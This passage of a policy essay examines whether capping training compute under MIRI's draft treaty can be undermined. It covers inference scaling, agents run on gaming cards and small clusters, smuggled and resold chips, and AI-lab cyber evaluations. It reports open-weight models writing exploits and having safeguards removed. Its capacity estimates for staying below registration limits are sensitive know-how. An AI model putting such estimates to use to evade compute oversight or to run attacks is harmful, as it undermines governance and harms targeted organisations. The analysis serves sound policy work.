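Dividing those numbers gives a factor of 14.4, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude, rather than 1.4, which would be a factor of 25. The essay doesn't explain the difference. The two groups' training compute might differ by slightly less than a factor of ten, which would raise the rate, but the essay treats the gap as exactly one order of magnitude. On the long-document test, the smaller models needed about ten times as many tokens, a rate of 1.0.

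This seemingly small difference compounds over three orders of magnitude. The table shows what each rate implies for a 10^24 FLOP model to match a 10^27 FLOP one, assuming a constant rate and no plateau before that point.

| Exchange rate | Extra inference per tenfold saving in training | Extra inference for a thousandfold saving |
|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and Atkinson, lower end | 10 times | 1,000 times |
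| Ruiloba Portilla, from the token counts | 14 times | 3,000 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla, as stated | 25 times | 16,000 times |
| Ord's rule of thumb | 27 times | 19,000 times |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, upper end | 100 times | 1,000,000 times |

In the first version of his essay, Ord gives a rule of thumb that each order of magnitude of inference compute is equivalent to 0.7 orders of magnitude of training compute. His figure of 10,000 falls between the two figures from Ruiloba Portilla's data, so the exchange rate is reasonable.

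Someone could afford to try this on a short task. The nearest public model, gpt-oss-20b, uses 3.6 billion weights for each token, or about 7 × 10^9 FLOP. Suppose the larger model needs 5,000 tokens to answer a hard question. If the smaller model needs 3,000 to 16,000 times as many, it would use 15 to 80 million tokens. One H100 running at a tenth of its peak speed could produce them in 20 to 100 minutes.

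A long job needs much more compute. If the larger model needs 50 million tokens, a budget AISI has used in its hacking tests, the job would take one H100 between four months and nearly two years at the same multiples. Sixteen H100s would take 8 to 42 days if the work could run in parallel. A determined group might accept that for a few important tasks, but it couldn't run many agents this way.

Ord's example, in which 10,000 times more inference makes up for 1,000 times less training compute, stretches the trade too far. By Villalobos and Atkinson's figures, a saving that large can be expected only on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and even there it takes closer to 100,000 times the inference. They also warn that a model that already uses a lot of inference has less room to make this trade. Reasoning models, which have appeared since, already spend thousands of tokens on a hard question,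 so part of the 10,000-fold increase may already be used up.

As evidence that plateaus are receding, Ord cites OpenAI's o3, which used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model, and kept improving. But o3 and o1-mini are different models with different training, so the comparison doesn't show that o1-mini would have matched o3 with 10,000 times the compute. It does show that OpenAI had learned to train models that use a great deal of inference, which is worrying in its own way.

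A tenfold saving in training compute is much better supported. On many tasks, a model trained just under the limit in MIRI's ban could perform like one trained with ten times as much compute by using 10 to 25 times as many tokens. A training threshold should therefore include at least a tenfold margin.

### Repeated sampling and long agentic tasks

Ruiloba Portilla's benchmarks consist mostly of questions that a model can answer in one go. AISI's 2026 research covers tasks that a model cannot complete in one go. McFadyen and colleagues ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks, and added earlier AISI results from two sets of hacking tests. They gave each model five runs per problem, with much larger token budgets than usual.

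They also tested how best to use a fixed budget by comparing one long run with ten runs a tenth as long. They counted the ten runs as a success if any of them was right. The table gives the average gains in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Tokens, usual budget and raised budget | Gain from the raised budget | Gain from ten short runs instead of one long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 and 10 million | 0.3 | 28.3 |
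| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 and 5 million | 11.9 | 18.9 |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million and 10 million | 11.7 | 2.8 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million and 10 million | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million and 30 million | 0.3 | 2.8 |

The large gains from ten short runs are partly illusory, because counting a task as solved when any run is right assumes someone can recognise the right answer. On HealthBench, that would take a doctor. The method is more realistic for code, which tests can check, but the gains there were small. Feedback also mattered within single runs. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the software showed the model whether each answer was right, and 9 points when it didn't.

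Ten short runs helped older models more than newer ones on all five benchmarks, and on FrontierMath the three newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long run. This pattern is tentative because it comes from only six models. If it is real, repeated sampling lets a weaker model close part of the gap with a stronger one, as Villalobos and Atkinson would expect. Leaving out repeated sampling would then make inference look like a slightly poorer substitute for training than it is.

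Long tasks are different, and the hacking tests show this best. On AISI's set of short hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens per task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8% of these exercises were solved only in runs of 10 million tokens or more. AISI also built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, and found that performance did not level off between 10 and 100 million tokens. The tenfold increase improved results by up to 59% without requiring special skill from the operator. In later runs that McFadyen and colleagues analysed, two of five models levelled off, one at a low score and the other, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, near the top.

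The curves keep rising partly because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI plotted the fewest tokens any model had needed for a task against the time a skilled person would take. A task ten times as long needed roughly five to ten times the tokens. A larger budget therefore brings longer tasks within reach. A benchmark that contains only short tasks lacks these tasks, so its curve flattens early, which probably explains some of the plateaus in Ruiloba Portilla's data.

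Extra inference has a large effect on measured ability. AISI estimates the length of hacking task, in human time, that the best models complete 80% of the time. Raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased that length from about 2 hours to about 14. With the smaller budget, AISI had found that the length doubled every 4.7 months as models improved. At that pace, a sevenfold gain would take about 13 months, but using twenty times the tokens produced it at once, with no new training.

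Larger inference budgets make published models more capable than their usual test scores suggest, which is a problem for a regime that caps only training. This doesn't mean older models can catch up with newer ones, which gain more from large budgets. AISI found that the frontier trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. On the simulated network attack, GPT-4o averaged 1.7 steps with 10 million tokens, while Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released eighteen months later, averaged 9.8 with the same budget. Even if GPT-4o had gained the full 59% from ten times the tokens, it would have added only about one step. At one step per tenfold increase, it would need about eight such increases to match Opus 4.6, far more than anyone could run.

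On long tasks, inference seems to add to what training provides more than it replaces it, so a cap that prevented the training of better models would hold back capabilities more than results on short benchmarks suggest. But AISI compares models by release date, not training compute, and Opus 4.6 differs from GPT-4o in training methods as well as scale. AISI says the ability to use a large inference budget seems to depend on the model, but it doesn't identify the cause. If the cause is reinforcement learning on agentic tasks, a modest amount of extra training might give an old model much of the benefit, and that training would be easier to hide than a new pre-training run.

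The two gpt-oss models would be a good test of this, since they share a developer and a release date but differ ninefold in training compute. Researchers could run both on AISI's hacking tasks at budgets from 1 to 100 million tokens, using both single long runs and many short ones. If the smaller model needed about 14 times the tokens to match the larger one, the rate from GPQA would hold for agents too. If the smaller model's performance levelled off before it matched the larger one, a training cap would be more effective than that rate implies.

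## What it takes to run agents on small hardware, and what such agents can do

Larger token budgets make a published model more capable, but only for someone with a machine that can run it. A regime can safely ignore small clusters only if they run few agents, or run only models too weak to matter. Arithmetic gives a fair estimate of how many agents fit on a machine and how fast they work, but their capability has to be tested.

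### Memory, bandwidth and batching

To run at a useful speed, a model needs its weights in the chip's memory. The memory required is the number of weights multiplied by the bytes used for each. Developers usually store each weight in 8 or 16 bits (one or two bytes), but people who run models privately often compress weights to 4 bits, which loses some quality. At 4 bits, a model takes up half a gigabyte per billion weights.

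An agent also needs memory for its context, the text of the session so far. For every token the model has read, the software stores intermediate results, called the KV cache, so that the model doesn't have to process the whole session again before each new token. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, half of the 36 layers keep 1,024 two-byte numbers for each token, or about 37 KB per token. Kimi K2.6, a much larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, needs about 70 KB per token.

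Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a benchmark that replays real sessions in which coding agents fixed problems in public software. Sessions last up to 200 turns. The average request carries about 27,000 tokens of context, and the longest about 131,000. On gpt-oss-120b, an average session therefore takes 1 GB of memory beyond the model's weights, and the longest nearly 5 GB. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) argues that the usual models of chip performance leave out memory capacity, one of the main limits on agents.

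Speed depends mostly on memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip reads its memory. To produce a token, the chip has to read every weight that the token uses, so the maximum speed is the bandwidth divided by the size of those weights. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card with 24 GB of memory, reads about 1,000 GB a second. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B takes 13.5 GB at 4 bits, so its maximum speed on that card is about 75 tokens a second. Intelligibberish (2026), an unsigned website and so a weak source, gives 30 to 40 in practice.

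Many recent models use only a small part of their weights for each token. Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B has 35 billion weights but uses about 3 billion at a time, so its ceiling on the same card is nearly 700 tokens a second. The website lists 100 to 120 tokens a second, because the chip spends most of its time on other work when it has so few weights to read. Such a model needs as much memory as a large model but runs almost as fast as a small one.

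A chip can also batch sessions, reading the weights once and applying them to several sessions together. Inference is mostly matrix multiplication, which is most efficient when a chip processes many requests at once, as Tom's Hardware explains. Each session slows down as others join, but total output rises. A private user running one agent therefore wastes most of a big chip's capacity, while a cloud provider with thousands of customers wastes little.

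### A gaming card

At 4 bits, Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B takes 17.5 GB of the RTX 4090's 24 GB. The software also needs some memory, which leaves about 5 GB for context. At 50 KB per token, which is between the figures for gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.6, that is enough for three or four average sessions, but even one of the longest sessions would not fit. The owner could have the agent summarise its history more often, or move part of the context to the computer's main memory or disk. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, describes moving context this way as normal practice for long sessions on data-centre chips too.

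A single agent would produce 100 to 120 tokens a second, several times faster than people read. Four agents running at once would each get at least 25 to 30 tokens a second, and more if batching helps.

### A model of 120 billion weights on one data-centre chip

gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion weights, which take about 59 GB at 4 bits. An H100 has 80 GB. That leaves about 15 GB for context once the software has taken its share, enough for some fifteen average sessions or three of the longest.

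Artificial Analysis left this model out of its first results, so the speed has to come from the bandwidth rule. An H100 reads about 3,350 GB a second, and gpt-oss-120b uses 5.1 billion weights per token, or 2.6 GB. The ceiling is about 1,300 tokens a second. If an H100 reaches the same sixth of its ceiling as the gaming card did, one agent would get about 200. Fifteen agents would get 13 each if batching brought no gain, and in practice probably several times that. (This is a rough estimate, since the one-sixth comes from a different model, a different chip and a weak source.)

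A desktop workstation can hold the same model. Nvidia's DGX Spark has 128 GB of memory but reads it at 273 GB a second, a twelfth of the H100's rate. It could run one agent at perhaps a few tens of tokens a second, which is slow for a business but fine for someone willing to leave it running overnight.

### A trillion weights below the treaty's limit

Kimi K2.6 has about a trillion weights, which take up 500 GB at 4 bits each. A standard Nvidia server with eight H200 chips has 1,128 GB of memory, leaving about 600 GB that could hold the context of more than 300 average sessions. The server's memory is below the 1,280 GB at which MIRI's draft treaty would require registration, and its computing speed is half of the treaty's other limit.

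The chips couldn't serve that many at a useful speed. The nearest published results are for DeepSeek V4 Pro, another very large open-weight model, on the Artificial Analysis benchmark. The benchmark counts how many agents a system can serve per megawatt of chip power while each gets at least 20 tokens a second. Forkast, a news site, reports 91,507 agents per megawatt for Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra chips, and says this is roughly twenty times the H200's figure. That implies about 4,600 agents per megawatt for the H200, which at its rated 700 watts is about three agents per chip, or 26 for the server.

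This could be too low for a skilled operator. Artificial Analysis set up the H200 test itself, without Nvidia's help, and expects tuned configurations to do better. Newer chips would raise the number more. By the same method, each chip in the GB300 rack serves about 130 agents. Four of them have 1,152 GB in total, so they would also escape registration, and at the rack's efficiency they would serve about 500 agents. Four chips on their own would do worse, because part of the rack's advantage comes from spreading the work over many linked chips. Nvidia also usually sells them in larger sets. But an unregistered cluster of recent chips could plausibly run a hundred agents or more.

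Some published figures suggest far more agents per chip, but at least one seems to overcount them because it includes context that the chip fetched from its cache, which takes little compute. SemiAnalysis measured 17,397 tokens a second per chip for GLM 5.3, Z.ai's open-weight model with 744 billion weights, on an AMD accelerator that gave each user 82 tokens a second. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 200 agents per chip, but the first figure seems to include the cached context.

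| Machine | Model at 4 bits | Memory for weights | Average sessions that fit | Agents and speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One RTX 4090, 24 GB | Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 17.5 GB | 3 or 4 | One at 100–120 tokens a second, or four at 25 or more |
| One H100, 80 GB | gpt-oss-120b | 59 GB | About 15 | One at about 200, or fifteen at 13 or more |
| Eight H200s, 1,128 GB | Kimi K2.6 | 500 GB | Over 300 | About 26 at 20, judging by DeepSeek V4 Pro |

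### How long a serious job takes

These speeds are less of a handicap in recent hacking tests than the token budgets suggest, because the agent doesn't write most of the tokens. AISI, for example, limits its simulated attack on a company network to 100 million tokens, which would take about 58 days to write at 20 tokens a second.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts the cost of a 100-million-token run with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 at about $85. Anthropic's list price for that model was $5 per million tokens of new input, $25 per million tokens of output, and $0.50 per million tokens of context reread from the cache. The run would have cost $500 if all its tokens had been new input, so nearly all of them must have been old context, which the benchmark counts again at every step. Rereading 100 million tokens from the cache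 costs about $50, and the remaining $35 would buy at most about 1.4 million tokens of output.

An agent on the eight-chip server could write that much in about 19 hours, plus the time to read new results and wait for its tools. The server's 26 agents could make around thirty such attempts a day. A human expert would need about 20 hours, so each agent works at roughly human speed, around the clock. An estimate of the hardware needed for long agent sessions will be many times too high if it treats every token as fresh computation.

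But speed alone doesn't make the attempts succeed. In this simulation, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model AISI had tested by July, kept pace with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled.

### How far behind the frontier these models are

Epoch AI tracks general ability with its Capabilities Index, which puts scores from many benchmarks on one scale. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. The 8-point gap suggests a longer lag. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, according to Epoch AI, and at that rate 8 points take nearly seven months. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are also about 8 points apart, and OpenAI released them more than eight months apart. Four to eight months is therefore a safer estimate of the lag than four.

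The models in the three cases can be placed on the same scale.

| Model | Released | Score | Closed models with similar scores | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | February 2026 | 144.9 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (144.6, March 2025) | 11 months |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 140.8 | Between o1-mini (136.6, September 2024) and o1 (142.7, December 2024) | 8 to 11 months |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | Between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025) | 5 to 8 months |

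Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B is the predecessor of the model in the gaming-card example, and its score is for the version Alibaba hosts. The margins of error are several points wide, so each lag could be off by some months.

An 11-month lag for a model that fits on a gaming card agrees with an earlier study by Epoch AI. It found in August 2025 that models able to run on a single top gaming card, costing under $2,500, matched the best models of any size from 6 to 12 months before. Epoch AI warned that developers often tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be longer. Ahmad Osman, who works on running models locally, is more cautious about the largest open models. In *The Desktop Frontier* (2026), he forecast that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 would run on one 32 GB gaming card in about 18 months, around the end of 2027.

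For this question, the lag between open and closed models matters most in hacking, which AISI has tested with short tasks and longer simulated attacks. The 70 short tasks covered areas such as cryptography and reverse engineering, and models had five attempts at each, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. On the simulated attacks it matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Repeating the short tasks with 50 million tokens didn't change which closed models the open ones matched, which suggests that larger budgets don't close the gap or widen it much.

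AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence, since it has few of them. It also thinks its method slightly underestimates open models, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them. Epoch AI's October figure, a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks, is close to the top of AISI's range.

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, Moonshot's newer model, can do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. By contrast, they say, nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work.

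### Whether any existing model needs inference controls

MIRI's treaty does not limit inference as long as no existing system could cause a catastrophe when run or automate a large part of AI development.

The evidence on AI development is more reassuring. In November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the institute gave six models real tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard it expects of employees, not even Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its index. Agents on small clusters use weaker models than these. But Epoch AI's work differs from a laboratory's, and an agent that falls short of an employee could still speed up the people it works with.

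For hacking ability, by contrast, the strongest evidence comes from closed models. AISI describes Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, as among the largest jumps it has seen. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step attack simulations. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could turn many recent security patches for Firefox and Windows into working attacks without human help. On 1 September OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber risk, the top level of its own scale, which none of its models had reached before. Outside simulations, agents have broken into the systems of real organisations this year.

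Astra's rating may already break Scher and colleagues' condition if the condition is read literally, since it refers to a system that "has been trained", not one that anyone can download. But Astra's weights are closed, and OpenAI and its cloud partners run the model in large data centres that the treaty would put under inspection anyway. OpenAI can also refuse requests, cut off customers or switch the model off. A government worried about Astra needs rules for a few providers and good security for the weights, and has no reason to search for eight-chip servers. The treaty's weakness here is that it gives no power to restrict an old model, even in a declared facility.

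The worry about small machines comes from open-weight models, which are weaker than the best closed ones. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the highest cyber capability of any open-weight model at its release but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. CAISI and AISI then tested Kimi K3 together. According to The Decoder, it beat GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. Kimi K3's safeguards blocked none of the offensive work.

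But criminals don't need the best model. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes a security consultant who had seen hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easily GLM-5.2's restrictions can be removed. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token attack run costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' own prices.

The most worrying result for an open-weight model is from late October, when GLM 5.3 turned public fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Mozilla's fixes become public before the update reaches users, and they reveal where the flaw was. A victim would only have to click once. At 4 bits GLM 5.3 takes about 370 GB, so it fits on the eight-chip server with two-thirds of the memory to spare. According to *GLM-5.3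 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks so that selected security partners could examine the model first. It also published a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, with 320 billion weights. That version takes 160 GB, which eight 24 GB gaming cards could hold.

The programmer who writes jyn.dev argues that almost anyone with some savings can now run GLM-5.3 Flash day and night and automate attacks with little human involvement. That claim goes beyond the test results. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and no published evaluation shows an open-weight agent taking down a well-defended target by itself. Defenders can use the same models. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against an intrusion in July. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, expects such systems to stop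 far more attacks than they enable. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* raises the objection that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

Biology offers the best evidence that a model's dangerous knowledge doesn't automatically give its users a dangerous ability. In a randomised trial published in 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. About 5% of the group with AI and 7% of the group without it completed the central steps, a difference that chance easily explains.

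The result is reassuring about novices in 2025 but is weaker evidence about anyone else. So few people in either group finished that the trial could have detected only a very large effect, and the group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. The trial didn't test trained biologists, who may find a model's advice more useful. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models outperformed its PhD-level experts by up to 60% on open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, and were getting better at helping with laboratory work as it happened. These were largely closed models too. Nobody has published a similar trial with models from 2026, open or closed, so this trial is the best reason for calm about biology but also the most out of date.

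For models that anyone can download, the premise probably still holds if "dangerous" means able to cause a catastrophe, but it already fails if "dangerous" means able to do serious and repeated damage to ordinary organisations. Scher and colleagues wrote their condition about catastrophe, so a supporter of their treaty can still accept unmonitored clusters of this size in December 2026. That could change within months, though. If Epoch AI's lag of six to seven months applied to Astra, an open-weight model with similar hacking ability would appear in March or April 2027. AISI warns that its measurements don't predict whether open models will reproduce the jumps made this spring, and open models may take longer. But a model due for publication in spring 2027 is probably already in training, and a training ban can stop it only by taking effect before the run is finished.

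## Who holds the hardware: consumer GPUs, older chips and untraced accelerators

At 2025 prices, a server with eight H100-class chips costs about $250,000, which a criminal group could afford. Whether the authorities would learn of the purchase depends on what the group bought and from whom. Ownership records are good for most of the world's AI accelerators, incomplete for smuggled or resold ones, and almost useless for gaming cards.

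### Accelerators and their owners

Most public estimates of who owns AI chips come from Epoch AI, which bases them on chip companies' revenue, analysts' reports and news coverage. It counts accelerators designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. These companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to the company that owned them. Of the rest, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners. Koopmanschap and Barten call these units chips, but the numbers match Epoch AI's H100-equivalents. The table also uses Epoch AI's estimates that Google holds about 5 million (*Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, 2026) and that the five largest American cloud and internet companies own 71% of the total, up from 63% in early 2024. The second and third rows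 are calculated by subtraction from these figures.

| Owner at the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 25% |
| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 9.3 million | 46% |
| Other named companies, including xAI | 1.4 million | 7% |
| Chinese companies, without smuggled chips | 1.1 million | 6% |
| Everyone else | 3.4 million | 17% |

Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal which building it is in. Epoch AI has identified facilities that house only 15% of the total, or about 3 million H100-equivalents. But it looked only for very large sites, and most of the other chips belong to companies that could list the addresses if a government required it.

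More is known about which countries the chips are in. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. MIRI wants these two countries, which together hold more than four-fifths of that compute, to lead its treaty.

Regulators can also learn little about what chips are doing from knowing who owns them. Anthropic now rents xAI's whole Colossus 1 data centre, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. An ownership register would list those chips under xAI while they ran Claude.

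The stock has grown a lot since these counts. If it grew 2.6-fold in 2026, as 8-bit compute did over a recent year, the total is now around 50 million H100-equivalents. In the third quarter alone, Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equivalent to 2 million H100s, nearly twice the table's total for all Chinese companies.

### Accelerators missing from the records

Epoch AI thinks that smaller cloud companies specialising in AI, known as neoclouds, are probably the largest group in the "everyone else" row. The biggest of them, CoreWeave, has 850 megawatts of active data-centre capacity. If it gets as much computing power per megawatt as OpenAI does, it has about 780,000 H100-equivalents, nearly a quarter of the row. The row also includes companies that buy their own servers, national laboratories, and "sovereign AI" projects that governments support but companies mostly own. Koopmanschap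 and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this hardware, leaving around a million H100-equivalents unaccounted for.

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, in breach of US export controls. The middle estimate is 660,000, which would be about a third of all the compute in China. Epoch AI leaves these chips out of its main figure for China, so they are probably in the "everyone else" row, where they would make up a fifth of the total at the middle estimate and almost half at the high one.

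Splitting 660,000 H100s into groups of sixteen would make about 41,000 clusters, each too small to require registration under MIRI's treaty. The smugglers' customers probably haven't done this, because most people who pay a premium for smuggled chips want to train or serve large models. The chips are probably in ordinary Chinese data centres. They are hidden from the US government but not necessarily from China's, so a treaty that included China would have a much better chance of finding them than export enforcement does.

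China also makes its own accelerators. Huawei designed about 6% of the AI chips sold in 2025, and they come from a manufacturing chain separate from TSMC's. An authority that tracked new chips from TSMC's factories onwards would miss these chips, so it would need Chinese inspectors or records.

Many chips are also in transit or waiting for installation. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running if chips take one quarter to go from delivery to use, or 12 million if they take two. That leaves 4 to 8 million in warehouses, server factories and half-finished buildings, where they draw no power. Sixteen missing chips would be hard to notice among so many, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that chips are easier to divert during transport when a violation needs only a few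 of them.

### Gaming cards

None of these totals includes consumer GPUs, which Epoch AI doesn't count. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open whether these GPUs could be used to break an agreement. The most useful study is *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. It predates the release of GPT-5 and examines whether Chinese buyers could get around export controls by stockpiling gaming cards.

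IAPS simulated three versions of this effort through 2035. In the baseline, Chinese buyers import cards legally and keep the volume low enough to avoid provoking tighter controls. The second version, which IAPS considers implausible and uses as an upper bound, has them investing massively and keeping broad access to the market. In the third, better enforcement pushes part of the trade underground. A well-resourced effort could assemble hundreds of thousands or millions of cards over ten years, and better policy would cut that to about a third.

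A high-end gaming card costs less than a tenth as much as a data-centre GPU and offers three to six times as much theoretical performance per dollar. IAPS estimated that a data-centre GPU would train large models about three times faster than a gaming card in 2025, and about five times faster by 2035. A buyer of gaming cards would still get two to three times more training per dollar of chips, before paying for the extra electricity, space and networking. IAPS judged that the stockpile could quickly replicate GPT-4 and, within five years, train a model with the compute that IAPS expected GPT-5 to use, but this would not keep China level with the frontier. The stockpile would also amount to a fifth or less of the compute that IAPS expected China to get from its own chips, so the incentive to build one depends on how well Chinese chipmaking goes.

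#### What changes when the cards only run models

Most of the obstacles to training large models on gaming cards don't apply to running agents on them. Training a large model means linking thousands of cards so that they can exchange data constantly. IAPS lists driver software, the shape of the cards and Nvidia's licence terms, which forbid data-centre use, among the obstacles, though it thought a substantial engineering effort could overcome them. A model that fits on one card needs no links to other cards, and the ban on data-centre use doesn't cover a card in someone's home.

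The difference in speed remains, and IAPS attributes it mainly to the cards' lower computing speed and memory bandwidth, which also limit inference. An RTX 4090 has about 30% of an H100's memory and reads it at about 30% of the speed. But cards bought for inference can be anywhere. A million of them could run a million agents from a million addresses, so there would be no data center to find in satellite photos.

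Gaming cards also provide more memory for the money. The $500,000 that buys sixteen H100s would buy at least 160 gaming cards, with 3,840 GB of memory between them, three times as much as the H100s have. That many cards could count as a covered cluster under MIRI's treaty if they were in one room, but they wouldn't if they were spread over a few apartments.

Gaming cards lose some of this advantage with larger models. GLM 5.3 needs about 370 GB at 4 bits, so it would need to be split over at least sixteen 24 GB cards, and every token would pass through all of them in turn. This works because the cards pass on only a small amount of data per token, but it is slower and harder to set up than a single server. Gaming cards are therefore best suited to models that fit on one card, which trail the best closed models by about a year.

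#### Export rules for gaming cards

American export rules are far looser for gaming cards than for accelerators. According to IAPS, a company needs a licence to send high-end gaming cards to China, but the cards qualify for a special exception because they are not "designed or marketed for use in data centers". The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can refuse the exception. At the time of the study, Chinese buyers had partial legal access to the cards and some illegal access. IAPS also cites news reports that Chinese workshops were refitting gaming cards for AI work, sometimes by adding memory, and that resellers were stockpiling them.

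IAPS advised the bureau to keep the distinction for now, because it is hard to write a purely technical definition that chip designers can't get around. It also recommended refusing the exception to companies on the government's restricted list and to future cards that are highly suitable for large AI workloads. That second test suits a policy aimed at Chinese supercomputers but not one aimed at agents, because it would miss a card that can run one useful agent at home but is no threat as part of a supercomputer.

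A rule written with inference in mind would probably limit memory, since memory determines which models fit on a card. Manufacturers can build in limits when they choose to, as Nvidia did when it restricted the AI performance of some gaming cards to protect its data-centre sales. Buyers might respond by having memory added, as some Chinese workshops already do. Enforcement is also limited. IAPS described the US Bureau of Industry and Security as understaffed and dependent on outdated tools, with a budget of $191m and a request for $223m. Export rules also don't cover cards that people buy and keep in the United States.

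#### How many cards there are

Any figure for the number of useful cards is partly a guess. A card needs roughly 24 GB of memory to run a model like Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, and most gaming cards have less. IAPS thought that Chinese buyers with only partial access to the market could collect millions of high-end cards this decade, so the worldwide number is probably larger. A reasonable range seems to be 10 million (cautious) to 30 million (generous). At 30% of an H100 each, that many cards would equal 3 to 9 million H100s, or 6 to 18% of the roughly 50 million H100-equivalents in accelerators.

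Ten million gaming cards could run 10 to 40 million agents, depending on how many agents share a card. That is far fewer than the billions that Epoch AI estimates accelerators shipped through 2027 could run on efficient open models. Gaming cards also belong to millions of people, nearly all of whom use them for games, so someone who wanted a thousand would have to buy them or break into other people's computers. Criminals already hijack home computers to mine cryptocurrency, and a hijacked computer with a good card could run an agent instead.

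### Older data-centre chips

Nvidia's V100, from 2017, and A100, from 2020, trained many of the best-known models of their time. They are now old enough for data centres to replace them, and the retired chips can end up with anyone.

The number of older chips is uncertain. Epoch AI's count of Nvidia chips begins in 2022, so it leaves out most V100s. It lists sales of 215,200 A100s in the third quarter of 2022, equal to about 68,000 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic. Two years of sales at that rate would come to roughly 1.7 million A100s, or 540,000 H100-equivalents, though actual sales surely varied from quarter to quarter. That many A100s would have about one-fourth of the computing speed of the chips that Broadcom shipped in one quarter of 2026.

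Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan of these chips at three to six years. On that basis, A100s sold in 2022 would leave service between 2025 and 2028, and most V100s should be gone already. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* describes the true lifespan as controversial and notes that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in use. Chips stop training frontier models a median of 3.9 years after release, then go on doing other work.

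Companies often replace working chips because newer ones do more with the same electricity. Nvidia's B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100. The current compute shortage discourages replacement, since GPU rental prices rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. When the shortage eases, many A100s could go on sale at once.

Electricity matters much less to someone, such as a criminal group, who wants to run a handful of agents. An A100 draws up to 400 watts, so running it all day uses at most about 10 kilowatt-hours, which costs a dollar or two in most places.

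#### The second-hand market

Tracing is weakest after resale. Epoch AI's ownership estimates begin with the vendors' sales, so a chip that a cloud company sold on last year would still appear under that company's name. The buyer could be another cloud company, a university, a broker or a private individual. IAPS's reports of refitting and stockpiling concern gaming cards, but they show that Chinese dealers also have the skills and customers to handle old accelerators. The size of the trade in A100s and V100s is unknown, which makes a register harder to draw up.

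MIRI's treaty would end untracked resale once chips were registered, because moving them would need approval. It wouldn't recover chips that companies had already sold in small lots.

#### How fast old chips run current models

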